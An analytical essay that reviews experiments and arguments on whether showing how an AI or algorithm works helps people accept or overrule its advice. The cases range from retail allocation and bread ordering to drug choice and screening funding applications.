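As another form of transparency, Mishra and colleagues showed some participants two further verdicts from the same model, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the specifications. The researchers hoped people would be more careful when these disagreed, but the display changed behaviour only when they agreed. In those cases acceptance of correct recommendations rose from 70.8% to 80.0%, but the share of wrong recommendations that people overruled fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was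 right equally often whether the two verdicts agreed or not, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. Participants could not discover this because they never learned which of their decisions were right.

One explanation from Mishra and colleagues is that people learned more about how the AI had reached its answer but nothing new about the car. The factory heatmap, by contrast, led workers to evidence on the board. This may be why the workers caught more errors and the car buyers did not, although the radiologists also had heatmaps and caught fewer.

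### The dispute in medical ethics

Everyone in these experiments was shown the algorithm's recommendation, but doctors in a hospital may not open the program. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) bases part of its case for interpretable systems on this possibility. It argues against the ethicist Alex John London, who holds that medicine should prefer the more accurate system even if nobody can explain its results.

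London argues that AI, like medical treatments, should be judged more by testing than by explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium works is still uncertain. Evidence that these drugs helped patients justified their use. Theories that seemed to explain why a treatment should work, such as the one behind radical mastectomy, have sometimes led doctors to harm patients. A less accurate system means more missed diagnoses, and London writes that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance of benefits that make up for those missed diagnoses.

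Hatherley and colleagues reply that a system's accuracy in testing doesn't determine what happens to patients. If clinicians avoid black boxes because they distrust them, patients don't benefit, and designers have a reason to build interpretable systems even if the distrust is irrational. They also think the distrust may be rational. Some pathologists in an earlier interview study wanted an AI only to flag suspicious regions, which they would then examine themselves. For that purpose, a clinician might reasonably care more about why the system flagged a region than about how often it is right.

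The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. London allows that other benefits could justify a less accurate model, and Hatherley and colleagues accept that black boxes could do a lot of good. They mainly disagree about who has to produce the evidence. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the wider debate, also takes a middle position, finding a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously but not against every medical AI that lacks explanations.

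London's argument is incomplete as long as people make the final decision. A more accurate model produces more accurate decisions only if doctors use it and don't overrule too much of its good advice. But the gap between accuracy and patient outcomes, which Hatherley and colleagues stress, affects interpretable systems too. Doctors may misuse an accurate black box, but that doesn't show they will make good use of a less accurate system whose reasoning they can follow.

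Suppose doctors are right in 75% of cases unaided, 85% with a black box and 82% with an interpretable system. The black box raises accuracy by ten percentage points in the cases where doctors use it, and the interpretable system raises it by seven. The interpretable system therefore raises overall accuracy more only if doctors use it more than 10/7, or about 1.43, times as often. If they use the black box in 60% of cases, they would have to use the interpretable system in about 86% to match it. If they use the black box in more than 70% of cases, the interpretable system would give lower overall accuracy even if they used it every time.

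Interpretability might also involve no loss of accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that simple models can often match complex ones, especially on structured data such as medical records, and that developers can improve a model more easily when they can see how it works. One well-known model for predicting pneumonia deaths rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Its developers preferred a more transparent model in which they could see and correct this. London replies that the low figure was right for patients receiving normal care, and that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needs care. Either way, inspecting the model before anyone used it could prevent a serious error. An improvement made at that stage raises the algorithm's own accuracy, a, and doesn't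 depend on doctors spotting the problem one patient at a time.

In the heatmap experiments, the radiologists accepted more correct recommendations when they saw heatmaps. This is some evidence against the view of Hatherley and colleagues, who doubt that adding explanations to a black box can solve the problem. They argue that such explanations only approximate what the model does, and that highlighting part of a scan gives a doctor who disagrees with the result little reason to accept it. If the heatmap finding holds up, hospitals could get some of the benefits of interpretability without replacing the more accurate model.

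### Does showing the workings increase use?

In *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (2021), Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues asked 450 students of operations management whether they wanted an explanation of how any advice they received was produced, and about 95% did. The researchers then gave the class a stock-selection problem and some advice from a simple algorithm. Students who were told how the algorithm worked followed its advice less often than those who were not. So if doctors say in a survey that they prefer interpretable systems, that is weak evidence that they would use them more.

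In a later laboratory experiment on demand forecasting, Haubitz and colleagues found that explaining a simple algorithm made people use its advice less, while explaining a complex one made them use it more, even though the advice was identical. This is a problem for the argument from adoption, because a model that a doctor can follow from start to finish is usually simple.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether people choose a model more often when they can see how it works. Participants had to predict how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, and 180 of them first had to decide whether to use a model or rely on themselves for all 20 predictions. Some saw charts of how the model used temperature, time of day and four other factors. Of those who saw the charts, 63.9% chose the model, compared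 with 60.2% of those who did not see them, and the difference was not significant. Letting people adjust the model's predictions made a much larger difference.

Across all 280 participants, including a further group who always saw the model's predictions, those who saw the charts had an average error of 109 bicycles, compared with 116 for those who didn't. This difference wasn't significant either, and Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed nearly 1,300 participants to detect an effect of this size reliably. They also suggest that people may not have paid much attention to the charts, which they saw before starting and which didn't explain individual predictions. So the experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit. But a rise from 60.2% to 63.9% means using the model only 1.06 times as often. In the hospital example, that would offset a loss of little more than half a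 point of the black box's ten-point advantage.

Pinzger (2025), in *The effects of disclosing an algorithm's inner workings and analytic thinking*, found a larger effect in one of two experiments. Participants played the head of a toy company and chose a sales forecast after seeing one from a product manager and one from a data scientist's algorithm. They then reported how much weight they gave each. In the first experiment, with 196 people, explaining the algorithm made almost no difference. In the second, with 90 people, the average weight on the algorithm's forecast was 47% among those given little information about the algorithm, 60% among those given a medium amount and 59% among those given detailed information.

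Pinzger interprets this as a curve on which reliance rises and then begins to fall as people receive too much information. The rise from low to medium was statistically significant, but the one-point fall was not, and it disappears when the weights are calculated from the forecasts people actually submitted (47%, 59% and 59%). The experiment therefore supports a plateau, with the detailed explanation raising reliance no more than the shorter one. People may need little information to reach that plateau. In the first experiment, even the group without an explanation knew that the algorithm combined data from several sources, and they already gave it a weight of 56%.

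Pinzger measured reliance but not whether the forecasts became more accurate. The explanations also mentioned that the algorithm analysed news articles and social media, and described how its developer had tested it. Participants may have relied on it more because it sounded sophisticated, which would fit the finding that explanations help complex algorithms and hurt simple ones. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that merely believing that an explanation is available can make people feel that they understand an algorithm, and this feeling can lead them to rely on it without good grounds.

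The evidence that people avoid black boxes is also mixed. Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which people rejected algorithms that seemed opaque. But in five experiments, You, Yang and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic versus Human Advice*, found that people mostly followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a person. If people already use a black box often, an interpretable system has less room to increase use. Where use is low, there may be ways to raise it without giving up any of the model's accuracy. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies, with 1,167 participants, in which people used an algorithm more when it carried a label saying that it was learning. A hospital could try a similar label, provided that it was true.

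## The view that interpretability leads people to overrule good advice

Haubitz and colleagues found that in demand forecasting, people who learned how a simple algorithm worked used its advice less than people who didn't. Some researchers think this reaction is typical. They think people who can see an algorithm's workings find something to object to, and that most of the objections are bad. They are therefore claiming both that showing the workings leads to more overrides and that the additional overrides do more harm than good. Evidence for the second claim is scarcer, because many experiments record only whether people took the advice. The experiment at Tapestry is important because the decisions were real and the company could see what happened to its sales.

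### The experiment at Tapestry

Allocators decided which products to send to shops, and how many, using the three-week average for half of their decisions and the machine-learning model for the other half. According to Brown, both models produced recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgement, so they had reason to overrule either one.

DeStefano and colleagues found that allocators accepted more of the machine-learning model's recommendations and got better results with it. When they overruled the average, shops ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and earned less revenue. The paper's abstract and Brown's account give only the direction of these differences, not how much revenue differed, how many decisions the experiment covered or what share of recommendations allocators accepted. A company therefore can't judge from these sources whether the effect is large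 enough to influence its choice of model.

The paper came out in October 2022 as an MIT working paper. Georgetown University has since announced that DeStefano's research is the basis of a piece in *Harvard Business Review*, which suggests that people may trust AI more if its workings are hidden from them.

Tapestry's experiment measured outcomes as well as adherence, but larger shipments tend to improve all three outcomes that Brown lists. A shop that receives more bags runs out less often and sells at least as many, even if it did not need the extra ones. None of the three measures includes the bags left unsold at the end of the season. If the black-box machine-learning model tended to recommend larger numbers, or if allocators who overruled the average mostly reduced its figures, the black box would look better on all three measures even if it overstocked some shops. Limited supply reduces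 this problem, because a bag sent to one shop is not available to another. Profit after discounts and unsold stock would still be a better test of which numbers were right.

### Overconfident troubleshooting

To find out why allocators preferred the model they couldn't understand, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten decision makers, two managers and two of the algorithm's developers. They concluded that staff engaged in *overconfident troubleshooting*, which means rejecting an interpretable algorithm's recommendation because they overestimate how well they understand a complex process.

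When a recommendation looks wrong and the model is a simple average, the allocator can look for the cause. The interviews suggested that allocators often made up a story connecting the model's inputs to its output. Suppose again that a shop sold 5, 10 and 8 bags in the past three weeks, so the recommendation is 8. An allocator who had expected to send 14 notices the 5 and remembers that a delivery arrived late that week. The allocator decides that the average is too low and sends 14.

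The story about the delivery may be true, but the earliest week has a weight of only 0.2. Even if the shop would otherwise have sold ten bags that week, the corrected average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9. The late delivery would justify one extra bag, and the allocator has added six. If the machine-learning model had recommended eight, the same allocator would have been just as surprised but would have had no weekly figure to blame for the recommendation.

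Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues write in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that the Tapestry interviews showed managers using what they could see of the model to confirm opinions they already held. The allocator in the invented example does the same, choosing fourteen first and then looking for a reason.

Interviews can show that staff reasoned this way, but they are weaker evidence that the reasoning was overconfident, because that depends on what the shops later sold. The poorer results with the average suggest that the overrides were bad on the whole, but they combine overrides based on a real late delivery with overrides based on a guess. A company could separate the two by asking staff to record a reason for each override and comparing the reasons with later sales. Some allocators may also have overruled the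 model to show that the company still needed their judgement. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) and *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) both analyse this career motive.

### What else differed between the two models

The allocators knew that their peers had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model. DeStefano and colleagues call this *social proofing the algorithm*, after people's tendency to follow others they assume know more when a situation is unclear. They argue that the combination of peer involvement and a model that staff could not question raised acceptance, so opacity is only part of their explanation.

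Tapestry compared an interpretable model with an opaque model that also had the backing of colleagues. To separate the two influences, it would have needed to test each model both with and without peers involved in its development. An interpretable model with the same backing might have done just as well. Trusting the colleagues' work may also have been sensible. Experienced allocators who test a model can catch mistakes before anyone else uses it, so their involvement is some evidence that the model is good.

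The models' inputs differed too. The average ignores promotions and holidays, so an allocator who knows that a promotion starts next week has a good reason to adjust its figure. The machine-learning model already takes promotions into account, so the same adjustment would count them twice. Even a perfectly calibrated allocator would overrule the average more often in those weeks.

Altintas and colleagues add that the company was switching from the average to the new model at the time. Staff may have seen the average fail for years, but they had not yet had time to see the new model fail. A longer trial might have narrowed the difference in acceptance.

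DeStefano and colleagues call the two models' performance similar, but if the machine-learning model was even slightly better, part of the revenue difference came from the models rather than the overrides.

A company can learn a good deal from the Tapestry experiment if it plans to replace a simple model with a complex one and involve its staff in building the new model. The experiment is a much weaker guide to whether a company should hide the workings of a model it already has, because Tapestry did not test that.

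### Ordering bread when demand is uncertain

Altintas and colleagues (2024) did make that comparison. They used the same algorithm throughout and varied what they told participants about it. The task was the *newsvendor problem*, in which a seller must order stock before knowing how many customers will come. Participants managed an imaginary bread shop and decided each day how many loaves to order.

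The best order in this problem often looks like a mistake. Suppose a loaf costs $1, sells for $4 and is worthless the next day. A missed sale loses $3 and an unsold loaf loses $1, so it pays to keep adding loaves until the chance of selling the last one falls to 25%. If demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 950 loaves, the best order is 725, although average demand is 500. The shop will have bread left over on three days out of four. A manager who orders 500 every day will waste less bread but earn less.

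The analysis covered 609 college graduates whom the researchers recruited online and paid partly according to their profit. Some faced volatile demand of 50 to 950 loaves a day, and others steady demand of 450 to 550. The researchers did not tell them these ranges. After ordering alone for five days, most participants used an algorithm for 30 days. Each day they entered their own order, saw the algorithm's recommendation and chose one of the two. A control group ordered without recommendations throughout.

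The algorithm learns from past sales, essentially by raising its order after the shop sells out and lowering it after a day with leftovers. It ended up about 3% from the best quantity. One group learned only general facts about the algorithm, which made it a black box to them. Other groups learned why it made its recommendations, saw a decision tree showing step by step how it calculated them, or received both explanations. A further group saw a running total of the algorithm's profit beside their own. The table shows how often each group chose the algorithm's order.

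| What participants learned | Steady demand | Volatile demand | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts only | 40.1% | 50.1% | 45.2% |
| Why it recommends an order | 41.7% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| How it calculates the order | 29.9% | 46.1% | 37.9% |
| Both why and how | 33.5% | 37.8% | 35.7% |
| Running total of its profit | 41.2% | 54.8% | 48.2% |

(For the group that saw only the calculation, Altintas and colleagues print an overall figure of 39.9%, but their figures for steady and volatile demand give 37.9%, which also fits their significance tests.)

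People who saw the calculation used the algorithm less. Adoption was clearly lower than in the black-box group among those who received both explanations, but among those who saw only the calculation, the difference could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.074). Together, these two groups had 37% adoption, compared with 46% for the black-box group and the group that learned only why, a gap unlikely to be due to chance.

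Learning why the algorithm made its recommendations did not reduce adoption, so people were put off by something about the arithmetic rather than by explanations in general. From participants' comments, Altintas and colleagues concluded that people who could work out the recommendation themselves came to believe, wrongly, that they could also improve on it. They call this *computational overconfidence*.

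This is stronger evidence than Tapestry's that showing an algorithm's workings can itself cause overrides, because the algorithm, its inputs and its developers were the same for everyone. The comparison is less clean for the running-total group, which the researchers recruited four months after the rest. That group's adoption rate did not differ significantly from the black-box group's.

### What the overrides cost

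The bread-shop experiment is less informative about whether the overrides did harm. The algorithm earned significantly more than the average participant in every group, and only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than it did. Participants could have earned about 10% more by always following it. But Altintas and colleagues do not report profit separately for each explanation, so the experiment measured the effect of interpretability on adherence but not on the quality of decisions.

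Lower adherence probably did reduce profit, but people who understood the calculation could also use it to choose their own order before seeing the recommendation. Someone who reached 700 loaves this way, saw a recommendation of 705 and kept the 700 would count as having rejected the algorithm, but would lose almost no profit. No group matched the algorithm's profit, so nobody can have copied it perfectly, but partial copying could explain some of the difference in adoption. Participants recorded their own order every day, so the researchers could have checked for copying by comparing how far each group's own orders were from the recommendations.

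The cost of rejecting the algorithm's recommendations also depends on how much demand varies. Always following the algorithm would have raised profit by 3% when demand was steady and by 27% when it was volatile. If every rejected recommendation cost the same, nine more rejections per 100 recommendations would have reduced profit by roughly 0.4% with steady demand and 4% with volatile demand. A company whose sales hardly vary may therefore lose little by letting staff see and overrule a simple algorithm.

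Participants also had no private information, such as news of a street festival or a late delivery, on which to base an override. Demand was random, so they could beat a nearly optimal order only by luck. An allocator with years of experience might use the same explanation to spot a real error, so the losses in the bread shop may overstate those where staff have useful information of their own. However, the researchers paid participants for higher profits and tested whether they understood the explanations, so carelessness is unlikely to account for the whole effect.

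### Does uncertainty make the effect stronger?

DeStefano and colleagues limit their conclusion to conditions of "high perceived uncertainty". Their argument about peers supports this limit, since people have more reason to follow colleagues when they are unsure what to do. But an experiment in a single uncertain setting can't show that uncertainty matters.

The bread shop offers a comparison only for the effect of explanations, because participants had no peers to follow. With steady demand, adoption was 41% among people who had not seen the calculation and 32% among those who had. With volatile demand, the drop was similar, from 50% to 42%.

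Altintas and colleagues suggest that explaining the calculation reduces adoption more when demand is less variable. That was true of participants who saw only the calculation. Their adoption was 10 points below the black-box group's with steady demand and 4 points below it with volatile demand. But for participants who received both explanations, the gap was larger with volatile demand, at 12 points compared with 7. Neither difference was statistically significant. If overconfident troubleshooting caused most of the effect at Tapestry, a company with predictable sales should expect about the same drop in acceptance.

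Participants did use the algorithm more overall when demand was volatile, choosing its order 48% of the time, compared with 38% when demand was steady. Earlier research had found instead that people reject algorithms more when outcomes are uncertain. Participants facing volatile demand may have had less confidence in their own orders.

The 30-day average does not show how behaviour changed over time, however. The regression results imply that people with volatile demand were about 27 points more likely to choose the algorithm's order on the first day they could. This gap shrank by about a point a day and was gone by about the 25th day. Altintas and colleagues suspect that people judged the algorithm by how close it came to each day's demand, although its purpose was to maximise profit over many days. By that standard, even a perfect order of 725 loaves looks like a failure on a day with 300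 customers. Allocators use a model for whole seasons, so the last days of the experiment may be a better guide to their behaviour than the average.

Participants' reported trust in the AI did not match how much they used it. At the end, those facing volatile demand rated their trust at 3.8 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for those facing steady demand, even though the volatile-demand group had used the AI more. Participants who received both explanations reported slightly more trust than the black-box group (4.3 compared with 4.1) but used the AI least of all. A company that surveyed its staff after explaining an algorithm might conclude that the explanation had worked, even though staff were overruling the algorithm more often.

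### Algorithms that look too simple

Overconfidence is one possible reason why people reject an algorithm after seeing its calculation. Another is that they expected something more sophisticated. The three-week average at Tapestry uses three numbers and three weights, and the bread-shop algorithm mostly reacts to whether the shop sold out. Someone who expected artificial intelligence might find either one disappointing.

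Demand-forecasting experiments by Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (*Production and Operations Management*, 2022) support this explanation. The advice was identical throughout, so its quality could not explain why some participants used it less. Participants used the advice much less when they thought the algorithm was too simple for the task, but thinking it too complex had no significant effect.

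This finding shows that people were responding to appearances, but it concerns their use of advice, so it does not establish that their decisions became less accurate. Outside a laboratory, a model's simplicity may be informative. For example, an allocator who learns that a model ignores holidays has found a real limitation and may be right to trust it less in December.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about complex models. If people reject algorithms that look too simple, a company can explain a sophisticated one without increasing overrides. If they reject any algorithm whose steps they can follow and argue with, a clear enough explanation of the sophisticated one will also lead to more overrides. Haubitz and colleagues' finding that explaining a complex algorithm increased its use favours the first prediction. The bread-shop result fits either, because the algorithm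 was simple and participants could follow every step. Tapestry could have tested the predictions by explaining its machine-learning model to half of the allocators who used it.

Explanations also increased overruling in at least one medical task. Clement and co-authors (2024) studied dosing decisions for drugs that prevent the body from rejecting a transplanted organ, and found that withholding explanations raised adherence to the recommended doses. Too little of the drug risks rejection, and too much can cause infections and other harm. The result concerns adherence, which helps patients only if the recommended doses are better than the ones clinicians would otherwise choose.

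*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* cites a study in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, which gives some reason to expect that overrides are often mistakes. But a clinician may have examined the patient that morning and noticed a symptom that isn't in the records. If the hospital withheld explanations to raise adherence, that clinician would find it harder to tell whether the algorithm had taken the symptom into account.

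## The view that explanations persuade people even when the algorithm is wrong

Suppose the hospital shows explanations, and the clinician who noticed a new symptom that morning is about to lower the recommended dose. The program displays three fluent sentences supporting its figure. The clinician reads them, decides that the symptom probably doesn't matter, and accepts the dose. If the symptom did matter, the explanation has prevented a helpful override.

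Some researchers think the main danger of explanations is that they make people overrule an algorithm less often, even when people would otherwise have corrected a mistake. Staff at Tapestry did the opposite, overruling a model more often when they could see how it worked. If the researchers are right, h and c both fall in the accuracy calculation, because people reject fewer correct recommendations and correct fewer wrong ones. Under the break-even condition, this often raises overall accuracy, since a reasonably accurate algorithm is right much more often than it is wrong. So evidence that explanations mislead people when the algorithm errs does not show that explanations lower overall accuracy.

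### Medical students with explained advice

The most detailed evidence comes from the experiment with medical students in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In it, 257 students in their clinical years each worked through 15 cases, for a total of 3,855 decisions. Each case asked them to choose the right drug from five options. The cases came from a bank of 817 exam questions, of which the language model GPT-4o answered 73.4% correctly. The students were right 61.7% of the time on ten similar questions without help.

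Half of the students saw only the AI's advice, and the other half also saw a paragraph of medical reasoning. In one case, a 68-year-old man with an earlier heart attack needed a drug to lower his blood fats. The AI put 70% on atorvastatin and 30% on fenofibrate. Its explanation covered his blood results, described atorvastatin as a first-line drug for very high-risk patients, and gave fenofibrate as the alternative if atorvastatin did not work well enough.

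Students divided 100 points among the five drugs before seeing the advice and again afterwards. The payment rule rewarded honest probabilities. Khanna and colleagues define accuracy as the share of points on the right drug, so a student who put 80 points on the right drug scored 80%, even though the student had chosen correctly.

Explanations raised average accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right (from 87.4% to 93.7%) and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong (from 14.3% to 9.4%). The AI was right 73.4% of the time, so the net gain was about 3.3 points (0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9).

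Khanna and colleagues call the opposite effects a "transparency paradox", but they are compatible with this net gain. If the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would lower overall accuracy only if 6.3a were less than 4.9(1 − a), where a is the AI's accuracy, which means an accuracy below about 44%. These students would have done much better without such an AI. The effects might not stay the same size, though. Students learned the right answer after each case, so they would probably have noticed that a very poor AI was unreliable and trusted its explanations less.

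Even with explanations, students averaged between 70% and 72%. They would have scored 73.4% by putting all 100 points on the AI's first choice every time.

That comparison also shows a problem with the measure, which gives higher scores for certainty. A student might know nothing about the cases except that the AI is right 73.4% of the time. If the student honestly puts 73.4 points on the AI's choice and divides the rest equally among the other options, the average score is about 56%. Putting all 100 points on the AI's choice raises the average to 73.4%, even though the student would prescribe the same drugs either way.

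Some of the 6.3-point gain may therefore have come from students who had already chosen the right drug and became surer of it. Khanna and colleagues also recorded whether the right drug received the most points, but their main results do not use this measure, so the net gain of 3.3 points does not mean that 3.3 more patients in every hundred would receive the right drug.

Students became more certain when they were given explanations, whether the AI was right or wrong. That certainty can matter in itself, because a doctor who is sure of a wrong answer is less likely to order another test.

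### How a good explanation could mislead

Khanna and colleagues explain the result with a model of how students change their minds. It starts from Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let p be the probability that a student gives the recommended drug before seeing the advice. If the AI is wrong, the model assumes that it is equally likely to name any of the four wrong drugs. After seeing the recommendation, the student should give the recommended drug a probability of

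pa / [pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)/4].

When there is an explanation, the model multiplies pa in both places by a *persuasiveness weight*, exp(λq), where q is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily explanations sway this student. A weight of 1 changes nothing, and a larger weight moves the student further towards the AI's choice.

A student who has no idea which of five drugs is right gives each a 20% chance. An unexplained recommendation from an AI with 73% accuracy should raise the recommended drug to 73%. Adding an explanation with a persuasiveness weight of 2 raises it to 84%. If the AI is right, the explanation has added 11 percentage points to the right drug. If it is wrong, the other four drugs share 16% instead of 27%, and the right one drops from about 7% to 4%.

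The weight readers give to explanations does harm because it is the same for good and bad advice. A language model can argue equally fluently for either, so readers who treat fluency as a sign of accuracy will be misled. Khanna and colleagues assume that the explanations were, on average, equally good for both kinds of advice. They inferred persuasiveness from how students moved their points, not from ratings of the text.

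The study measured over-reliance by calculating how accurate the AI would have to be to justify each student's change of mind. With explanations, the average was 88.2% when the AI was right and 79.2% when it was wrong, both above its true accuracy. But without explanations the figures were 83.9% and 75.8%, so explanations added only three or four points. The students had also been told only that the AI was more than 70% accurate, so a guess of 80% was consistent with their instructions.

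Khanna and colleagues also conclude that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad, because explanations increased the size of their revisions more when the advice was wrong. This evidence is weak. Even without explanations, students revised more after wrong advice, probably because it contradicted their own view more often.

If the points are treated as shares of decisions, students who had explanations made half as many harmful overrides and about a third fewer helpful ones. Per 100 cases, they made about 4.6 harmful and 2.5 helpful overrides, compared with 9.2 and 3.8 without explanations. The overrides that remained were therefore slightly better on average.

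Telling students how uncertain the AI was did not remove the harm. Some students saw a single recommended drug, and others saw the AI's top two with a probability for each, as in the atorvastatin case. When the AI's first choice was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 3.1 points in the single-drug format, a difference that could be due to chance, and by 6.6 points in the two-drug format. Khanna and colleagues suspect that a convincing explanation made an uncertain recommendation seem confident. Among students who saw explanations, however, those shown two drugs still put more points on the right answer in these cases than those shown one (11.6% compared with 7.3%), perhaps because the second drug was sometimes right.

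### Which students gained and which lost

Explanations did the most harm when a student's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. These students kept an average of 35.7 points on the right drug after unexplained advice, but only 21.3 after explained advice. Explanations helped when the student was wrong and the AI was right, raising the points on the right drug from 74.6 to 88.4.

These effects are almost the same size, but the averages imply that the AI was right and the student wrong in nearly 30% of cases, while the reverse was true in only about 8%, so the students gained overall. For specialists who were more accurate than the AI, the reverse would be more common, and the same two effects could lower their accuracy.

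To look for this pattern among the students, Khanna and colleagues grouped them by how accurate and confident their first answers were. The table shows the effect of explanations on each group in percentage points. The last column weights the effects by the AI's accuracy of 73%.

| First answers | AI right | AI wrong | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate, confident | +5.0 | −5.9 | +2.1 |
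| More accurate, unsure | +3.6 | −12.4 | −0.7 |
| Less accurate, confident | +14.9 | −3.7 | +9.9 |
| Less accurate, unsure | +4.8 | −3.0 | +2.7 |

(Khanna and colleagues print +2.3 for the first group, but the two effects give +2.1.)

The accurate but unsure students lost the most when the AI was wrong. Without explanations they put 22.4 points on the right drug in these cases, more than any other group, and explanations cut this to 10.0. A hospital has good reason to worry about this, because these are the people whose objections it most wants to hear. But their net loss was only 0.7 points, and with the same effects they would have gained from explanations if the AI had been right more than about 78% of the time. The analysis was exploratory, and the loss is too small to establish that explanations harm competent people in general. Dividing students into four groups by accuracy alone gives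 the most accurate quarter a net gain of about 0.4 points. (The appendix prints a loss of 2.0, which does not match the effects in the same table.)

### Explaining only some recommendations

If explanations help in some cases and harm in others, a hospital might show them selectively. Khanna and colleagues used their results to simulate two such policies. One shows explanations only when the AI is confident, which covers 52% of cases, and the other only to the less accurate half of users. They report gains of 4.4 and 4.7 points respectively, compared with 3.3 for explaining everything, and recommend that regulators allow selective explanation.

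The comparison is misleading because 4.4 and 4.7 are the average gains only in the half of cases where people see an explanation, and there is no gain in the other half. Averaged over all cases, each policy raises accuracy by about 2.3 points, a point less than explaining everything. The more accurate half of students also benefited from explanations on average, though by less, so withholding explanations from them lowers their accuracy.

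Khanna and colleagues also compare each policy with an ideal one that explains only correct recommendations, and they credit the ideal with 6.3 points. Their own formula gives 4.6, because the AI is right in only 73% of cases. Explaining everything therefore achieves about 70% of the possible gain, not the 52% they report. (Their dollar figures have a separate error. Avoiding errors in 3.3% of 500 million diagnoses, at $11,000 each, would be worth about $180 billion, not $1.8 billion.)

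Selective explanation could still work if a hospital could identify cases where explanations do more harm than good. Given the average effects in this experiment, that happens in groups of cases where the AI is right less than 44% of the time. The AI's own confidence did not help identify such groups, since the AI was right in 74.4% of the cases where it was confident, which implies about 72% in the rest. A better confidence score might help, but a hospital that had one could also warn its doctors directly. People might also come to treat a missing explanation as a warning, a reaction the simulation does not include.

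### Screening applications at MIT Solve

In the drug cases, explanations still improved accuracy overall. A field experiment on real funding applications found more agreement with the AI but no improvement in accuracy. MIT Solve, a platform that supports social entrepreneurs, receives hundreds of applications to its yearly competitions, and volunteers and staff screen out the weak ones. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, in which 228 people screened 48 applications and made 3,002 decisions. They worked without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the application, or with the recommendation and a written rationale.

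Screeners who saw the AI's recommendations were 19% more likely to agree with them than screeners working without AI, especially when the AI recommended rejection. An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, isolates the effect of the written rationales. Screeners judged each application on objective criteria, which they could check against the facts, and on subjective criteria, which called for an opinion. When the AI recommended rejection on subjective grounds, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. Rationales made no difference to how often they followed recommendations to pass an application or to reject it on objective grounds.

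Experts and other screeners responded in the same way. However, "expert" in this experiment meant anyone connected with MIT Solve as an employee, sponsor or reviewer. These people knew the competition, but some may have known little about health technology.

Lane and colleagues judged the quality of the decisions by comparing them with ratings from a separate panel of experts. In the 2025 version of the study, AI recommendations improved on human screening with or without rationales, but adding rationales brought no further improvement. The conclusion of a later version, as quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, was that "black-box recommendations improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". The versions differ on whether explained recommendations were better than no AI, but in both, adding the rationale did not help.

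Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, described the downside in the ESSEC Knowledge podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. Experts later gave high ratings to some applications that the AI had recommended rejecting. Screeners who saw only the recommendation overruled it in about 80% of these cases, but those who also read the rationale overruled it in only about 40%, so c fell by about half for wrong rejections.

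A loss this large would normally lower the quality of decisions, unless rationales also prevented harmful overrides. Suppose one in ten of the AI's rejections is wrong. A 40-percentage-point drop in c would then mean four fewer good decisions per 100 rejections. To offset that, the share of correct rejections that people overrule would have to fall by about 4.4 percentage points. That is plausible if rationales made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong rejections.

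MIT Solve might prefer unexplained recommendations even if the number of errors stays the same. This was the first round of the competition, so later judges could still reject a weak application that passed, but a good one that failed was eliminated. Lane and colleagues also warn that rationales may lead people to reject unconventional ideas with high potential, which are especially important to a competition for new ideas.

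Lane and colleagues think people accepted persuasive text instead of checking the application themselves. GPT-4 generated both the verdict and the rationale from patterns in its training data, and the rationale was not a record of how it had reached the verdict. In the earlier version, screeners who clicked more while considering a rejection on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, particularly when they had a rationale. This fits the idea that checking protects people from bad advice, but screeners who already disagreed may have clicked more to find support for their view.

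### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Seeing an algorithm's calculations can also make it harder for people to correct its errors. This was the most surprising result of the four apartment-price experiments, in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed a total of 3,800 participants the same predictions with or without the formula behind them.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms much too high. Participants who could see the formula could see the source of this error, yet in the first experiment they stayed closer to the inflated price than those who saw only the prediction. Another apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had a known sale price. People estimated that price most accurately without any model, less accurately with a black box, and least accurately with a visible formula.

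Seeing the formula did not help with ordinary apartments. People followed the visible two-input model no more closely than the hidden eight-input one. Following it more closely would have helped, because their adjustments made the predictions less accurate on average.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then tested several explanations. The second experiment divided the prices by ten to match typical American ones, in case participants had no feeling for New York prices, but the result was the same. In the third, people estimated every price before they heard about the model, and the visible formula no longer made errors harder to correct. They may have noticed the strange layout while making their own estimate. The earlier experiments had asked participants to guess the model's prediction first, which may have anchored those who could work it out to a high price.

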